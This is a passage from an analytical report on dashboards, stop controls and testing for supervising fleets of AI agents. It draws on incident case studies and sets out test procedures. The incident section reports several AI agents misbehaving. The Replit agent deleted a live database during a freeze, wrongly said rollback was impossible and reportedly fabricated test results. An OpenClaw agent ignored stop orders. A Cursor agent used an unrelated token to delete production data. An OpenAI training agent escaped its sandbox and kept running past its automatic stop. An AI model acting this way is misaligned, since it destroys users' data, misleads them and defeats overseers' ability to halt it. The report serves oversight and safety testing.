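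| A sandbox or virtual machine around the agent | 9 |

The four products without a documented stop are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene between the request and the result.

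A blank in the Index doesn't prove that a feature is missing. Staufer and colleagues write "None" when they have confirmed that a product lacks a feature and "None found" when public sources don't mention it. They read documentation and tried demonstrations where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues could therefore easily have missed a stop button that appears on the screen but not in the manual.

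Conversely, the Index counts a documented stop even if it takes a minute to work or leaves a background script running. It also counts pause and stop together, although the shop's operator needs both. A buyer can use the Index to decide which vendors to question, then ask each one to demonstrate the controls.

### What current products show when several agents run at once

The agent view in Anthropic's Claude Code shows all of a user's background sessions on one screen, grouped under "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed". Each row shows the session's name, a time, and its latest status or question. GitHub has a similar panel for its Copilot agent. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, users can follow details there including live progress, token usage (the amount of text the model has processed) and session length.

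The table uses "None found" as the Index does, so it doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

| What the operator needs | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|
| Active tasks | Sessions grouped by state, with the latest status or question | List of active sessions, each with a live log |
| Scope | Permission modes and rules in the settings; none found in agent view | None found in the panel |
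| Safety control status | None found | None found |
| Pause | Interrupt the turn, then reply to continue | None found |
| Redirect | Reply within the session | Send a message during the session |
| Stop | Task list or a typed command | "Stop session" button |

Both products let users stop a session. According to Anthropic, the "/tasks" command in Claude Code lists whatever is running in the background of the current session and lets the user stop it. The Prompt Shelf, a website about AI tools, also lists a "claude stop" command that ends a particular session. GitHub puts its stop button in the log viewer, so a user looking at the list of sessions may have to open the right one first, which matters more with nine agents than with two.

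Redirecting an agent is also easy but not always quick. GitHub's *About agent management* suggests steering an agent when the user realises the original request had the wrong scope. According to GitHub's *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks* (2025), Copilot adapts once its current tool call finishes, so a slow tool delays a redirect just as it delays a cooperative stop.

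The bigger weakness for an operator is that these screens direct attention to the agents that ask for it. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* promotes the feature as a way to "jump in only when Claude needs you", but an agent that has misunderstood its limits has no reason to ask for help. At 03:20, agent 6 would be listed under "Working" with the other eight while it read customer records. Claude Code does ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it, but Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments.

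Microsoft's *Agent sessions and where agents run* describes how the sidebar in VS Code, the company's code editor, shows each session's pending file changes next to the session's name. This is a small improvement over a status label because a list of changed files, unlike the label, is evidence of what the agent has done. For a penetration test, the equivalent would be the machines contacted and the accounts created, as counted by the network filter.

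It would be unfair to judge these programming tools as control rooms. A programmer can usually inspect the agent's changes before they reach customers, so missing a problem while the agent runs means some rework. A firm that adapted such a screen for attacks on a live network would have to add the scope and safety readings itself.

### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis also call for help when they need it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time. That is about one person for every 43 vehicles, although some of the vehicles will have been parked. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one person for every three vehicles, and the operator Pony.ai had reached one for every 20 by early 2025 and was aiming for one for every 30.

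Waymo's ratio rules out the idea that people are secretly driving the cars, but it doesn't show how often the cars request help. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 42 million seconds of work a week, and the fleet drives about 4 million miles, so staff could spend an average of up to about 10 seconds on each mile. The true figure may be far lower. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret, and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, said only that it "varies". Markey is a critic of the industry, but the companies' own letters confirm the refusals.

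The companies were more forthcoming about connection delay:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms to US staff, 250 ms to staff abroad | No figure |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No figure |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back to it | No figure |
| Zoox | No figure | 333 ms |
| Tesla, Aurora | No figure | No figure |

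No US federal standard limits latency in remote assistance. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but remote driving is a different task. Waymo says that the time from the car's question to the person's answer is "a matter of seconds". If it is 5 seconds, the two trips across the network account for 0.3 seconds when the person is in the US and 0.5 seconds when they are abroad, so most of the delay comes from the person, as with the shop's operator.

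Slow answers are tolerable because the car doesn't depend on them. Waymo says its cars resolve most of their queries before anyone replies, and that a car that loses its connection can find a place to pull over. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says the same of Aurora's trucks. In the fan-out formula, these vehicles have a very long neglect time. Aurora's staff respond only when a truck sends a request, so their 12-hour shifts are easier to defend than they would be if the job were to watch a screen for rare faults.

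Averages hide surges in requests, though. If 1,000 cars asked for help at once and each answer took 10 seconds, 70 people would need over two minutes to reach the last car. A citywide event, such as the power cut that disrupted Waymo's service, can produce such a queue.

Most of these companies let their staff advise the vehicle but not drive it. A Waymo assistant can suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car decides whether to take it. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that it had never used it outside training. Tesla, however, told the senator in its letter that, as a last resort, its staff may take direct control of a car moving at no more than 2 mph and then drive it at up to 10 mph.

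The speed cap limits how far a car travels during a delay. In 300 milliseconds, a car covers about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and nearly 9 metres at 65 mph. A rate cap similarly limits how much an agent can do during a delay. The security firm should lower that cap whenever a person takes over agent 6's session and works through it by hand.

Advice can also cause harm, even when the machine is free to reject it. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, though every company assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance. A system that asks for help because it is unsure is poorly equipped to judge the answer. If agent 6 asks whether a machine is in scope and a tired operator wrongly says yes, the agent has no reason to doubt the answer, so the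 scope filter has to catch the mistake.

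## Incidents in which an operator saw too little or stopped too late

Usage records count interruptions but rarely follow one failure from start to finish, as incident reports sometimes do. To work out which delay let the harm grow, an investigator needs the times of five events: the first wrong action, the first sign of it on a display, a person noticing it, the stop command and the effective stop. None of the accounts below gives all five times, and some omit the most important one.

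### Knight Capital: 45 minutes with the problem on the screen

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), reconstructs what happened. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings and agreed to pay $12 million. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

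Knight's order router ran on eight servers, splitting each customer order into smaller ones and sending them to exchanges. The servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the servers but forgot the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, and on the eighth server that setting still switched it on.

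Power Peg originally stopped trading once a customer's order was full. In 2005, Knight moved the step that counted the shares and never retested the function, so the eighth server kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had traded. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were full, but this information never reached the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second.

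| Step | Time in New York, 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|
| First sign | 08:01, in automated emails that named the fault |
| First unwanted trades | About 09:30, when the market opened |
| Notice | About 09:30, when senior staff saw positions building up |
| Stop command | Unknown |
| Effective stop | About 10:15, judging from the 45-minute duration |

The first sign came an hour and a half before the harm, when Knight's system began emailing a group of staff. It sent 97 emails before the market opened, each with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC doesn't say how many similar emails arrived on an ordinary morning. Even if these had been proper alarms, they would have come at more than one a minute, a rate the EEMUA 191 alarm guide classes as very likely unacceptable. A single alarm with a count of repeats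 would have been much harder to ignore.

When the market opened, senior staff were watching PMON, Knight's main risk monitor, which showed a large volume of positions building up in one account. But PMON generated no alerts and didn't display the account's limit, so viewers had to know it already. It also lagged and produced inaccurate reports when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these had come from.

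With the same faults, the shop's dashboard would show that the agents had contacted 27 machines, but not that they were permitted to contact 40. The count would lag when the agents were busiest and wouldn't show which agent had made each contact.

The limit that PMON left out was $2 million. After 45 minutes, Knight held about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own, a total of $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second. If the positions had built up evenly in that one account, an automatic block at the limit would have stopped the router after about one second. Knight already had an automatic shutdown triggered by losses for certain strategies of one trading group, but it had not connected anything similar to the router.

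Most of the 45 minutes therefore passed after people had noticed the problem. Knight stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the cause, at an average cost of about $10 million a minute. It had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight was probably under some commercial pressure to keep going, since the router alone handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, but the SEC doesn't say whether this influenced anyone.

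The technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, but incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the technicians had causal power but lacked epistemic access, because they didn't know what their intervention would do. Stopping the system takes much less knowledge than repairing it, since someone who disconnects the router doesn't have to know which server is at fault.

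The kill function that EU trading rules now require would have only partly helped Knight, because it cancels unfilled orders and Knight's were being filled. The firm needed to shut down the router.

Knight had also had a less expensive warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend disaster drill to generate price quotes on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved without considering whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticises Knight for reacting narrowly to such events. The shop's security firm would make a similar mistake if it found that one agent's scope filter had failed, restarted that filter and left the other eight agents unchecked.

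### Three deletions by AI agents

The best-known failures of AI agents in ordinary use are deletions. Much of the evidence comes from users' online posts, which include vivid detail but few clock times.

| Step | Replit, July 2025 | OpenClaw, February 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong action | 17 July, time unknown | Time unknown | Time unknown |
| First sign on a display | Unknown | On the user's phone, during the deletions | Unknown |
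| Notice | When the user returned to the project | During the deletions | After the deletion |
| Stop command | None reported | Several typed messages, which failed | None reported |
| Effective stop | The deletion finished by itself | When the user reached the computer, time unknown | The deletion finished by itself, reportedly in 9 seconds |

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from a user's written instructions. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, then returned to the project and found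 the database erased.

The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent, with no separate software enforcing it. Lemkin already had reason to doubt it would hold. In a post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he says he was eager to get back to work the previous morning even though Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes". The agent deleted the database at the end of that day.

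A dashboard can help operators avoid this mistake by showing which rules are enforced by software and which are only requests to the model. For example, it could label a freeze either "Freeze: requested" or "Freeze: enforced, write access removed". The shop's ban on the production database needs the same distinction, because "Production database: forbidden" on a screen could refer to a sentence in agent 6's instructions or a block in the network filter.

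Which delay dominated at Replit depends on what counts as the end of the incident. Nobody sent a stop command, and by the time Lemkin noticed the data loss, it was too late for one to help. He could still shorten the recovery, but the agent made that harder by telling him, according to Vanlightly, that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered everything he had lost. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

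The agent was therefore a poor source of information about its own failure. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* lists reports that the agent had also fabricated test results and data. The most quoted evidence in the case comes from screenshots described by SFist (2025), in which the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". These statements call for caution because a language model can write a convincing confession whether or not it describes what happened, and the same agent was wrong about the rollback.

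The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible". SFist reports that he announced a separation between development and production databases and better rollback. The separation matters more because it works even if the agent ignores every instruction and nobody is watching.

The OpenClaw case is closer to a pure failure of the stop control. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted that she had told it to check with her before acting on her email, then watched it delete messages from her inbox. She sent several orders to stop from her phone, but none worked, and she had to run to the computer to end the program.

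Yue noticed the problem as it happened and immediately decided to stop the agent, so almost all of the delay came from stopping it. She said the original error occurred because her inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation, which lost her instruction to wait for approval. Her account doesn't establish why the later messages failed. A typed message is the weakest kind of cooperative stop because it works only if the model obeys it.

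She could watch the agent from her phone but couldn't control it. The same could happen to the shop's operator under OWASP's standard, which requires alerts through several channels. An operator who gets an alert on a phone while away from the desk also needs a stop control on that phone, and the control has to reach the harness or the network filter without going through the conversation with the model.

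Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, reported that an agent in the code editor Cursor had deleted the company's production database with a single command to its hosting provider, Railway. The deletion took 9 seconds by his account, so no stop control would have been fast enough. Crane said the agent had used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. The command also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same storage volume. Railway later recovered the data.

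In the shop's example, display, sending and stopping alone take 11 seconds, so even an operator with instant reactions would have been 2 seconds too late. Killing the agent sooner would probably not have helped, because it had already sent the request. The protection has to come from either a token that can't delete the database or an approval gate in front of the command.

### The OpenAI training agent: an alert in minutes, a stop after hours

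On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet from a test environment that should have kept it offline. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the times from OpenAI's incident report. The timeline below starts at the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, so counting any earlier failed attempts would lengthen the total.

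| Step | Time since the first successful query |
|---|---|
| First sign: an automatic alert | About 12 minutes |
| Notice: a staff member acknowledges the alert | About 15 minutes |
| Automatic stop | Expected, but did not happen |
| Manual stop command | Unknown |
| Effective stop | About 2 hours 42 minutes |

The wait between acknowledgement and stop was about 2 hours 27 minutes, or 91% of the total. Without the time of the manual command, outsiders cannot tell how much of this wait came before staff decided to stop the system and how much came after. Staff may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked and not known there was a decision to make, or they may have known within minutes and struggled to find the right control.

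ABI Research blamed OpenAI's late response to the earlier escape, in July, on a lack of internal monitoring that could detect the attempted breaches. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced improvements to security and monitoring on 18 August. In September the monitoring raised an alert and a person responded in 3 minutes, but the agent kept running.

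An acknowledgement shows only that somebody has seen the alert. In many paging systems, acknowledging an alert also stops it from going to anyone else, which is sensible for a full disk but dangerous for a running agent. A safer design would keep the alarm on until an independent source, such as the network filter, confirmed that the agent was no longer active. If the agent was still active one minute after the automatic stop, the system could force-kill it and page a second person. In the OpenAI incident, this would have happened about 13 minutes after the first query.

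OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing flagged agents would have had a smaller but still large effect. If the 30 minutes ran from the alert, the rule would have required a pause about 42 minutes after the first query, two hours earlier than the actual stop. Such a rule also removes one reason for delay, because staff don't have to be sure something is wrong before they act.

Stan reports that OpenAI imposed a much broader pause after the incident, halting all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved. Kahn describes this as the second pause in less than three months.

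Two days before the incident, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed an executive order directing state officials to advance a kill switch for the most powerful models and to check regularly that it works. The regular checks seem the more useful of the two measures, because OpenAI already had an automatic stop and it failed when the company needed it.

### What Control Room's 35 seconds measures

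In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system to track and stop the jobs that run models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts model output within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene". *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, measures the time from slightly later, when Control Room receives the stop instruction, until the job can no longer continue at all.

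The two starting points are almost the same when software makes the decision. But a person who has decided to stop an agent still has to find the job and send the command, which can take a while, as it did when Yue had to run to her computer. Whichever starting point is meant, the 35 seconds is a stop latency and excludes the time the monitoring needs to detect a problem and the time a person needs to notice it and decide.

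凤凰网 describes how the stop works. Separate monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they either raise an alert or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room has marked the job as stopped and, if so, rejects the request.

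The delay occurs because the step that checks permission keeps recent answers in a temporary store, called a cache, to avoid a fresh check on every request. As with access tokens, a job can therefore continue for a short time on an old permission. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and aims for an immediate stop.

If Control Room had worked as described on 20 September, and staff had decided to stop the agent as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the incident would have lasted about 15 minutes 35 seconds. If the monitoring had paused the job itself, the incident would have lasted about 12 minutes 35 seconds, with 95% of that time passing before the alert. Faster detection could then shorten the incident much more than eliminating the last 35 seconds would.

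A 35-second stop latency could matter a lot for a faster agent. If the shop's stop latency were 35 seconds instead of 5, the total response time would rise from 41 seconds to 71, and the number of further reads from 82 to 142. Although 35 seconds is short compared with two and a half hours, the agent would make 70 reads in that time, which is over the shop's limit of 50.

The measurement may also end before the agent's activity does, because Control Room stops only the model, and a background script that the agent has already started can keep running without it. A firm that copied this design would still have to kill the agent's container or cut its network connection.

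Control Room "fails closed", meaning that if it breaks down, or somebody shuts it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until the service returns. An agent that disabled its own kill switch would therefore stop itself. A failure would also be more obvious than the frozen alarm software at FirstEnergy was in 2003, because researchers would notice within a minute or so that nothing was running. The drawback is that one fault can halt a lot of legitimate work, which a research company can probably tolerate more easily than a hospital could.

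OpenAI says that Control Room connects every research job that runs a model, including agents in training and evaluation. 凤凰网 reports that the fail-closed mechanism covers all research on frontier models and is still being extended to other research. It does not cover OpenAI's public products, which have their own means of taking a model offline.

### The San Francisco power cut: too many questions at once

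On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the slow replies added to the congestion.

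It is difficult to identify a first wrong action here, because each car's behaviour was cautious and, on its own, reasonable. The trouble came from the wait for a person's decision, and a better stop button would not have helped because the cars had already stopped. Waymo published no times for individual requests, so the longest wait is unknown, as is when staff recognised the surge. The company suspended its service that evening.

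A fault that affects every agent at once could overload the shop's operator in the same way. Suppose a network fault makes all nine agents unsure whether they are still in scope, so each asks for confirmation after every 10 seconds of work. If the operator takes 10 seconds to answer each request, a round of nine takes 90 seconds, and each agent spends 80 of those seconds waiting. The operator is busy the entire time and can't attend to agent 6's trace.

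An approval gate is safe only if the agent can wait without causing harm. A taxi waiting at a junction blocks traffic and possibly a fire engine. An agent that waits halfway through a test may leave a temporary account open on the client's machine. The firm should place its gates before such steps begin, or let the agent close the account before it waits.

Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which reduces the number of questions. The equivalent for the shop is to group identical requests, so that the operator has one easy decision to make in response to a message such as "9 agents have lost contact with the scope service; pause all?"

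### Where the missing cases are

An incident report can prove that a kind of failure is possible. Yue's account from February 2026, if accurate, shows that a user who is watching an agent cannot always tell it to stop, and a firm can test whether its own control has the same weakness. One case also shows that an agent can keep running for hours despite an alert, a prompt human response and an automatic stop.

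These cases can't show how common such failures are, because we don't know how often operators stopped an agent in time. If ten failures reached the news in a year, operators could have succeeded in half of 20 serious incidents or in 99% of 1,000. The number of timely stops may be large, since experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 9% of turns, but most of those interruptions have nothing to do with danger, and hardly any would make the news.

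The accounts also differ in who decided what to include. The SEC could investigate Knight without the firm's consent, but it took more than 14 months to publish its findings. OpenAI disclosed the September incident in five days and gave times to the nearest few minutes. Only nine days earlier, it had set out how it would track, investigate and disclose such cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so the company chooses what to publish. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment.

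Display delay may have contributed to more incidents than the published accounts suggest, because it is probably harder to recognise afterwards than a stop button that did nothing. A screen that was 15 seconds behind leaves little trace unless the software recorded both when each action happened and when it appeared on the screen, and few users would think to check.

The shop's security firm could collect its own statistics without waiting for public ones. It would record the same five times whenever an operator pauses or kills an agent, including false alarms and stops that worked. After a few hundred nights, it would know how often its operators succeed and which delay is usually the longest.

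## How visibility and stop requirements are tested

A security firm can record real stopping times only after it has started attacking its clients' networks. Until then, it has to rely on the vendor's word, on documents or on a test. The vendor's word may be too vague to check. According to CodeWall's *Safety & Guardrails*, the documentation of another penetration-testing agent, a user can stop any test "immediately" from the dashboard. Without a figure in seconds, a buyer can't tell whether a 10-second stop breaks that promise.

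### What a buyer can ask for under APTS

OWASP's *APTS* includes procedures for verifying its requirements and an appendix on customer acceptance testing, the tests a buyer runs before accepting a product. OWASP directs security reviewers to both. A buyer who wants a quicker first look can use the *APTS* evidence checklist, which lists five things to request: the rules for a sample engagement, a record of a safety demonstration, an audit log tied to a finding, a customer report, and a statement of the platform's version, claimed tier and AI models.

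A vendor could satisfy either list without showing that it has stopped an agent. The short list includes a "kill switch or safety-control" demonstration record, so a vendor could send a record of its rate limit instead of its kill switch. The longer list allows an "operator walkthrough" in place of a kill-switch record, and a vendor can explain a control without using it. The shop should ask for a record of an actual stop, with times.

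OWASP also suggests questions about each document, such as whether it is current and agrees with the others. Suppose the demonstration record shows the kill switch stopping every agent at 14:05:10, but the audit log for the same run shows an agent sending a request at 14:05:40. Either the stop failed or one of the clocks was wrong.

Nobody certifies platforms against APTS, so Astra, which is itself a vendor, warns that some claims may be unverified. It advises buyers to run the acceptance tests before deployment and to make vendors tie each answer to a requirement number.

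The Cloud Security Alliance's separate standard for test results does include certification. Under that standard, a weakness counts as confirmed only after someone reproduces it without the agent. The shop could not learn from such a certificate how fast the agent stops.

### A test for the shop's agents

Security alarm tests are a good model for testing dashboards. In a US Department of Energy (2023) test of radiation monitors, one person carries gamma and neutron sources to the monitor while the operator and a test conductor sit in the alarm station. The alarm must appear on the operator's screen within 5 seconds of sounding at the monitor, and the conductor marks a pass or a fail. They repeat the test for every screen. Timing starts at the monitor, so the result includes any delay in sending the alarm to the station.

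WBDG's *Arming/Disarming Keypad Test* (2016), a procedure for burglar alarms, requires live voice contact between the technician at the device and the operator at the workstation. Voice contact is enough to coordinate a test, but testers also need exact times, because a "pass" alone doesn't show whether the system had four seconds to spare or a tenth of a second.

The test below is written for the shop and isn't OWASP's procedure. It runs on a copy of the shop's network with fake customer records. Suppose the contract requires an action to appear on the screen within 5 seconds, and the agent's last effect to occur within 5 seconds of a pause or terminate command.

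1. Set the clocks of the operator's computer, the control server and the target machines from the same time source. Note any remaining difference before and after the test.
2. Have agent 6 request numbered pages that don't exist, such as "drill-0001" and "drill-0002", twice a second. The requests are harmless, and each one leaves a line in the web server's log.
3. Record a video of the operator's screen with a clock in view. The visibility latency is the time from a page number's entry in the server's log to its appearance on the screen.
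4. At a random moment, press pause or terminate and note the time.
5. Take the time of the last effect from the logs of the web server and the database. Keep watching until the agent's last access token has expired.
6. After a pause, resume and check that the numbering continues without gaps or repeats. After a termination, check that nothing restarts and that no test accounts remain.

The agent's own log can't be relied on to show the last effect, because it may end when the agent's process does. The assessor also needs to know which time the target's log records, because some web servers log when a request arrived and others log when they finished answering it. For a request that takes 40 seconds, those times are 40 seconds apart.

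The random moment in step 4 matters because many delays run on a cycle. If the software checks for stop commands every 10 seconds and the tester always presses stop just before a check, every stop will look fast. Clock errors matter most near the limit. If two clocks could differ by 0.2 seconds, a measured 4.9 seconds isn't a clear pass.

The page numbers also give a result that doesn't depend on clocks. If the server had received requests up to page 412 when the operator pressed the button, and the last request was for page 431, the agent made 19 more requests.

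Thirty trials of each command might produce these results (all invented):

| Measurement | Limit | Median | Worst case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action to appearance on the screen | 5 s | 2.1 s | 4.6 s | Pass |
| Pause command to last effect | 5 s | 1.4 s | 4.1 s | Pass |
| Terminate command to last effect | 5 s | 0.9 s | 31.2 s | Fail |
| Last effect to "stopped" on the screen | Never early | 0.8 s after | 29 s early | Fail |

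Terminate has a better median than pause but fails because of one trial, in which a background script kept running after the agent's main process exited, until Kubernetes' 30-second grace period ended. At 2 requests a second, that is 62 more requests, above the shop's limit of 50. In the same trial, the screen showed "stopped" 29 seconds early, so an operator would have had no reason to do anything more.

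The tester should record exactly which control they pressed. Escape's product has two, according to the company's *Guardrails for AI App Pentesting*. An administrator's switch cancels every running assessment, prevents new ones and skips scheduled ones, while a separate command cancels only one assessment. To test both, the shop could start two runs and schedule a third. The single command should stop one run and leave the other alone, and the administrator's switch should then stop the second and keep the third from starting.

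### Harder conditions

A stop that works on a quiet afternoon may fail on a busy night, so the tester should repeat the trials with faults and heavy work:

| Condition | How to create it | What the display should show |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | Run all nine agents at the rate cap | The age of the newest record, with a warning once it passes 5 seconds |
| Long tool call | Start a 90-second copy of a fake table | The copy as "running" from its first second; after a stop command, "stopping, 1 request outstanding" |
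| Active sub-agents | Have agent 6 start three sub-agents and a background script | All four listed under agent 6, and no "stopped" until all have ended |
| Lost network link | Disconnect the agents from the control server | "No contact for 12 seconds", not "idle" |
| Frozen dashboard | Suspend the program that feeds the screen | Old readings greyed out, with their age |
| Disabled scope filter | End the filter's process | "Scope filter: no signal", with any count that depends on the filter marked as unreliable |
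| Absent operator | Leave an alarm and an approval request unanswered | The time left, and whom the system will call next |

Each trial tests the agents' behavior as well as the display. When the link fails or the filter stops responding, the agents should pause by themselves, and testers should confirm the pause in the target's log. An unanswered approval request should stay on hold.

The scope filter needs another trial in which it keeps running and sending a normal heartbeat but lets every request through. A marked request to a dummy machine outside the permitted list should expose the fault.

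If the browser freezes, the dashboard can't grey anything out, and the stop button on the same page may not work either. The tester should therefore check that an alert reaches the operator's phone and that the operator can stop the agents from there.

Some combinations are also worth testing. For example, the tester can shut down the log server and then press terminate to check that the agents stop just as fast as with the server running, which OWASP requires.

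A system can fail even when every component works. Hemingway retells a story about a four-agent research system that passed every health check for eleven days while two of its agents messaged each other in a loop thousands of times a day. Nobody noticed until the $47,000 bill arrived. The story is second-hand, but testers can easily simulate the fault by having two agents keep asking each other the same question. A useful display would show that both agents were busy and that neither had produced a new result for ten minutes.

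The tester should also run ordinary nights without faults and count the unnecessary halts. OWASP suggests adjusting the conditions for automatic termination if more than 5% of the triggers are false.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a stop fails with probability p, independently each time. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find how high p could plausibly be after n successes, set that chance to 5%:

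*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

If no failures occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well for about 30 trials or more. With fewer trials, it is better to solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 directly, where p is the upper bound.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
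|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |

The single demonstration record in OWASP's evidence pack belongs in the top row. It proves that the kill switch exists and has worked once, but provides almost no evidence of how reliable it is.

In the invented results, one termination in 30 failed, so the best estimate of the failure rate is about 3%, with an upper bound of about 15%. If the vendor fixes the fault, the old trials no longer apply to the product, so the count restarts from zero.

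Trials are rarely independent. Thirty stop trials run in one evening share the same software version, network and task, and probably the same tester's habits. If the kill switch fails only when a background script is running, 300 successful trials without such a script would not expose the fault.

Survey statisticians use a rough correction for clustered results. Suppose the firm runs 10 trials a night for 30 nights, and results from the same night have a correlation of 0.5. Dividing the 300 trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5 gives the equivalent of about 55 independent trials. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. Ten more trials on the same night would barely lower it, so the firm learns more by varying the task, the load and the time of night.

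A script can run these trials unattended. At five minutes each, 300 trials take 25 hours. Getting the 10% bound separately for each of the seven conditions in the table takes 210 trials, or 17.5 hours. That is a small burden compared with a leaked customer table, though a vendor may object to tying up a test network for that long.

### Testing again after an update

A test result applies only to the version the firm tested. OWASP covers this in AR-017, "Safety Control Regression Testing After Platform Updates". Regression testing means rerunning old tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. AR-017 is a MUST only from Tier 2 up, so a Tier 1 vendor could replace its control server in March and still show buyers a kill-switch test record from January.

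Under two neighbouring Tier 2 requirements, the vendor must notify customers of updates that affect the platform's behaviour and track changes in the AI model. These requirements matter because the model, the part most likely to change, may belong to another company. NASA's software handbook lists updates to third-party components among the events that should trigger regression testing, and a language model the vendor rents is such a component.

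The contributor Hinotoi-agent (2026), in *docs*, supplied an optional form for recording model changes, which OWASP added to the standard's appendices in May. The form has space for a comparison of the agent's behaviour before and after the change, the decision on whether to reassess the platform, and evidence of any return to the old model. A buyer could ask for a completed form after each update, since a blank comparison would suggest that nobody had checked how the agent's behaviour changed.

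Which of the 210 trials the firm should rerun depends on what changed. After a change to the screen layout, it should rerun the visibility trials and check that the stop button still works. A new model might start more background scripts or make longer tool calls, so the firm should rerun the trials with sub-agents and slow tools. After a change to the control server, it should rerun all the trials.

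Protections can also weaken without an update. OWASP warns that someone may widen the agent's permissions for one test and never change them back. It recommends comparing the live list of permitted tools with the approved list at the start of every engagement. Software can make this comparison in seconds.

### Testing the person separately

The trials so far start when someone presses the button, so they don't measure the time spent noticing a problem and deciding to act. In the shop's example, that time was 30 of the 41 seconds.

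QGTM's *Kill-Switch Fire Drill* (2026), one of the few published drill results, tests only the stop mechanism. QGTM is an automated trading project, and the listed operator was also an automated agent. The drill's 19 tests checked the logic of the project's five restriction levels, including that the system never relaxes a restriction by itself and that the top level blocks every trade. All 19 passed, in a total of 0.87 seconds. These tests are useful to run after each code change, but the whole drill took less time than a person needs to read one alarm, so it did not test whether anyone would have noticed a loss.

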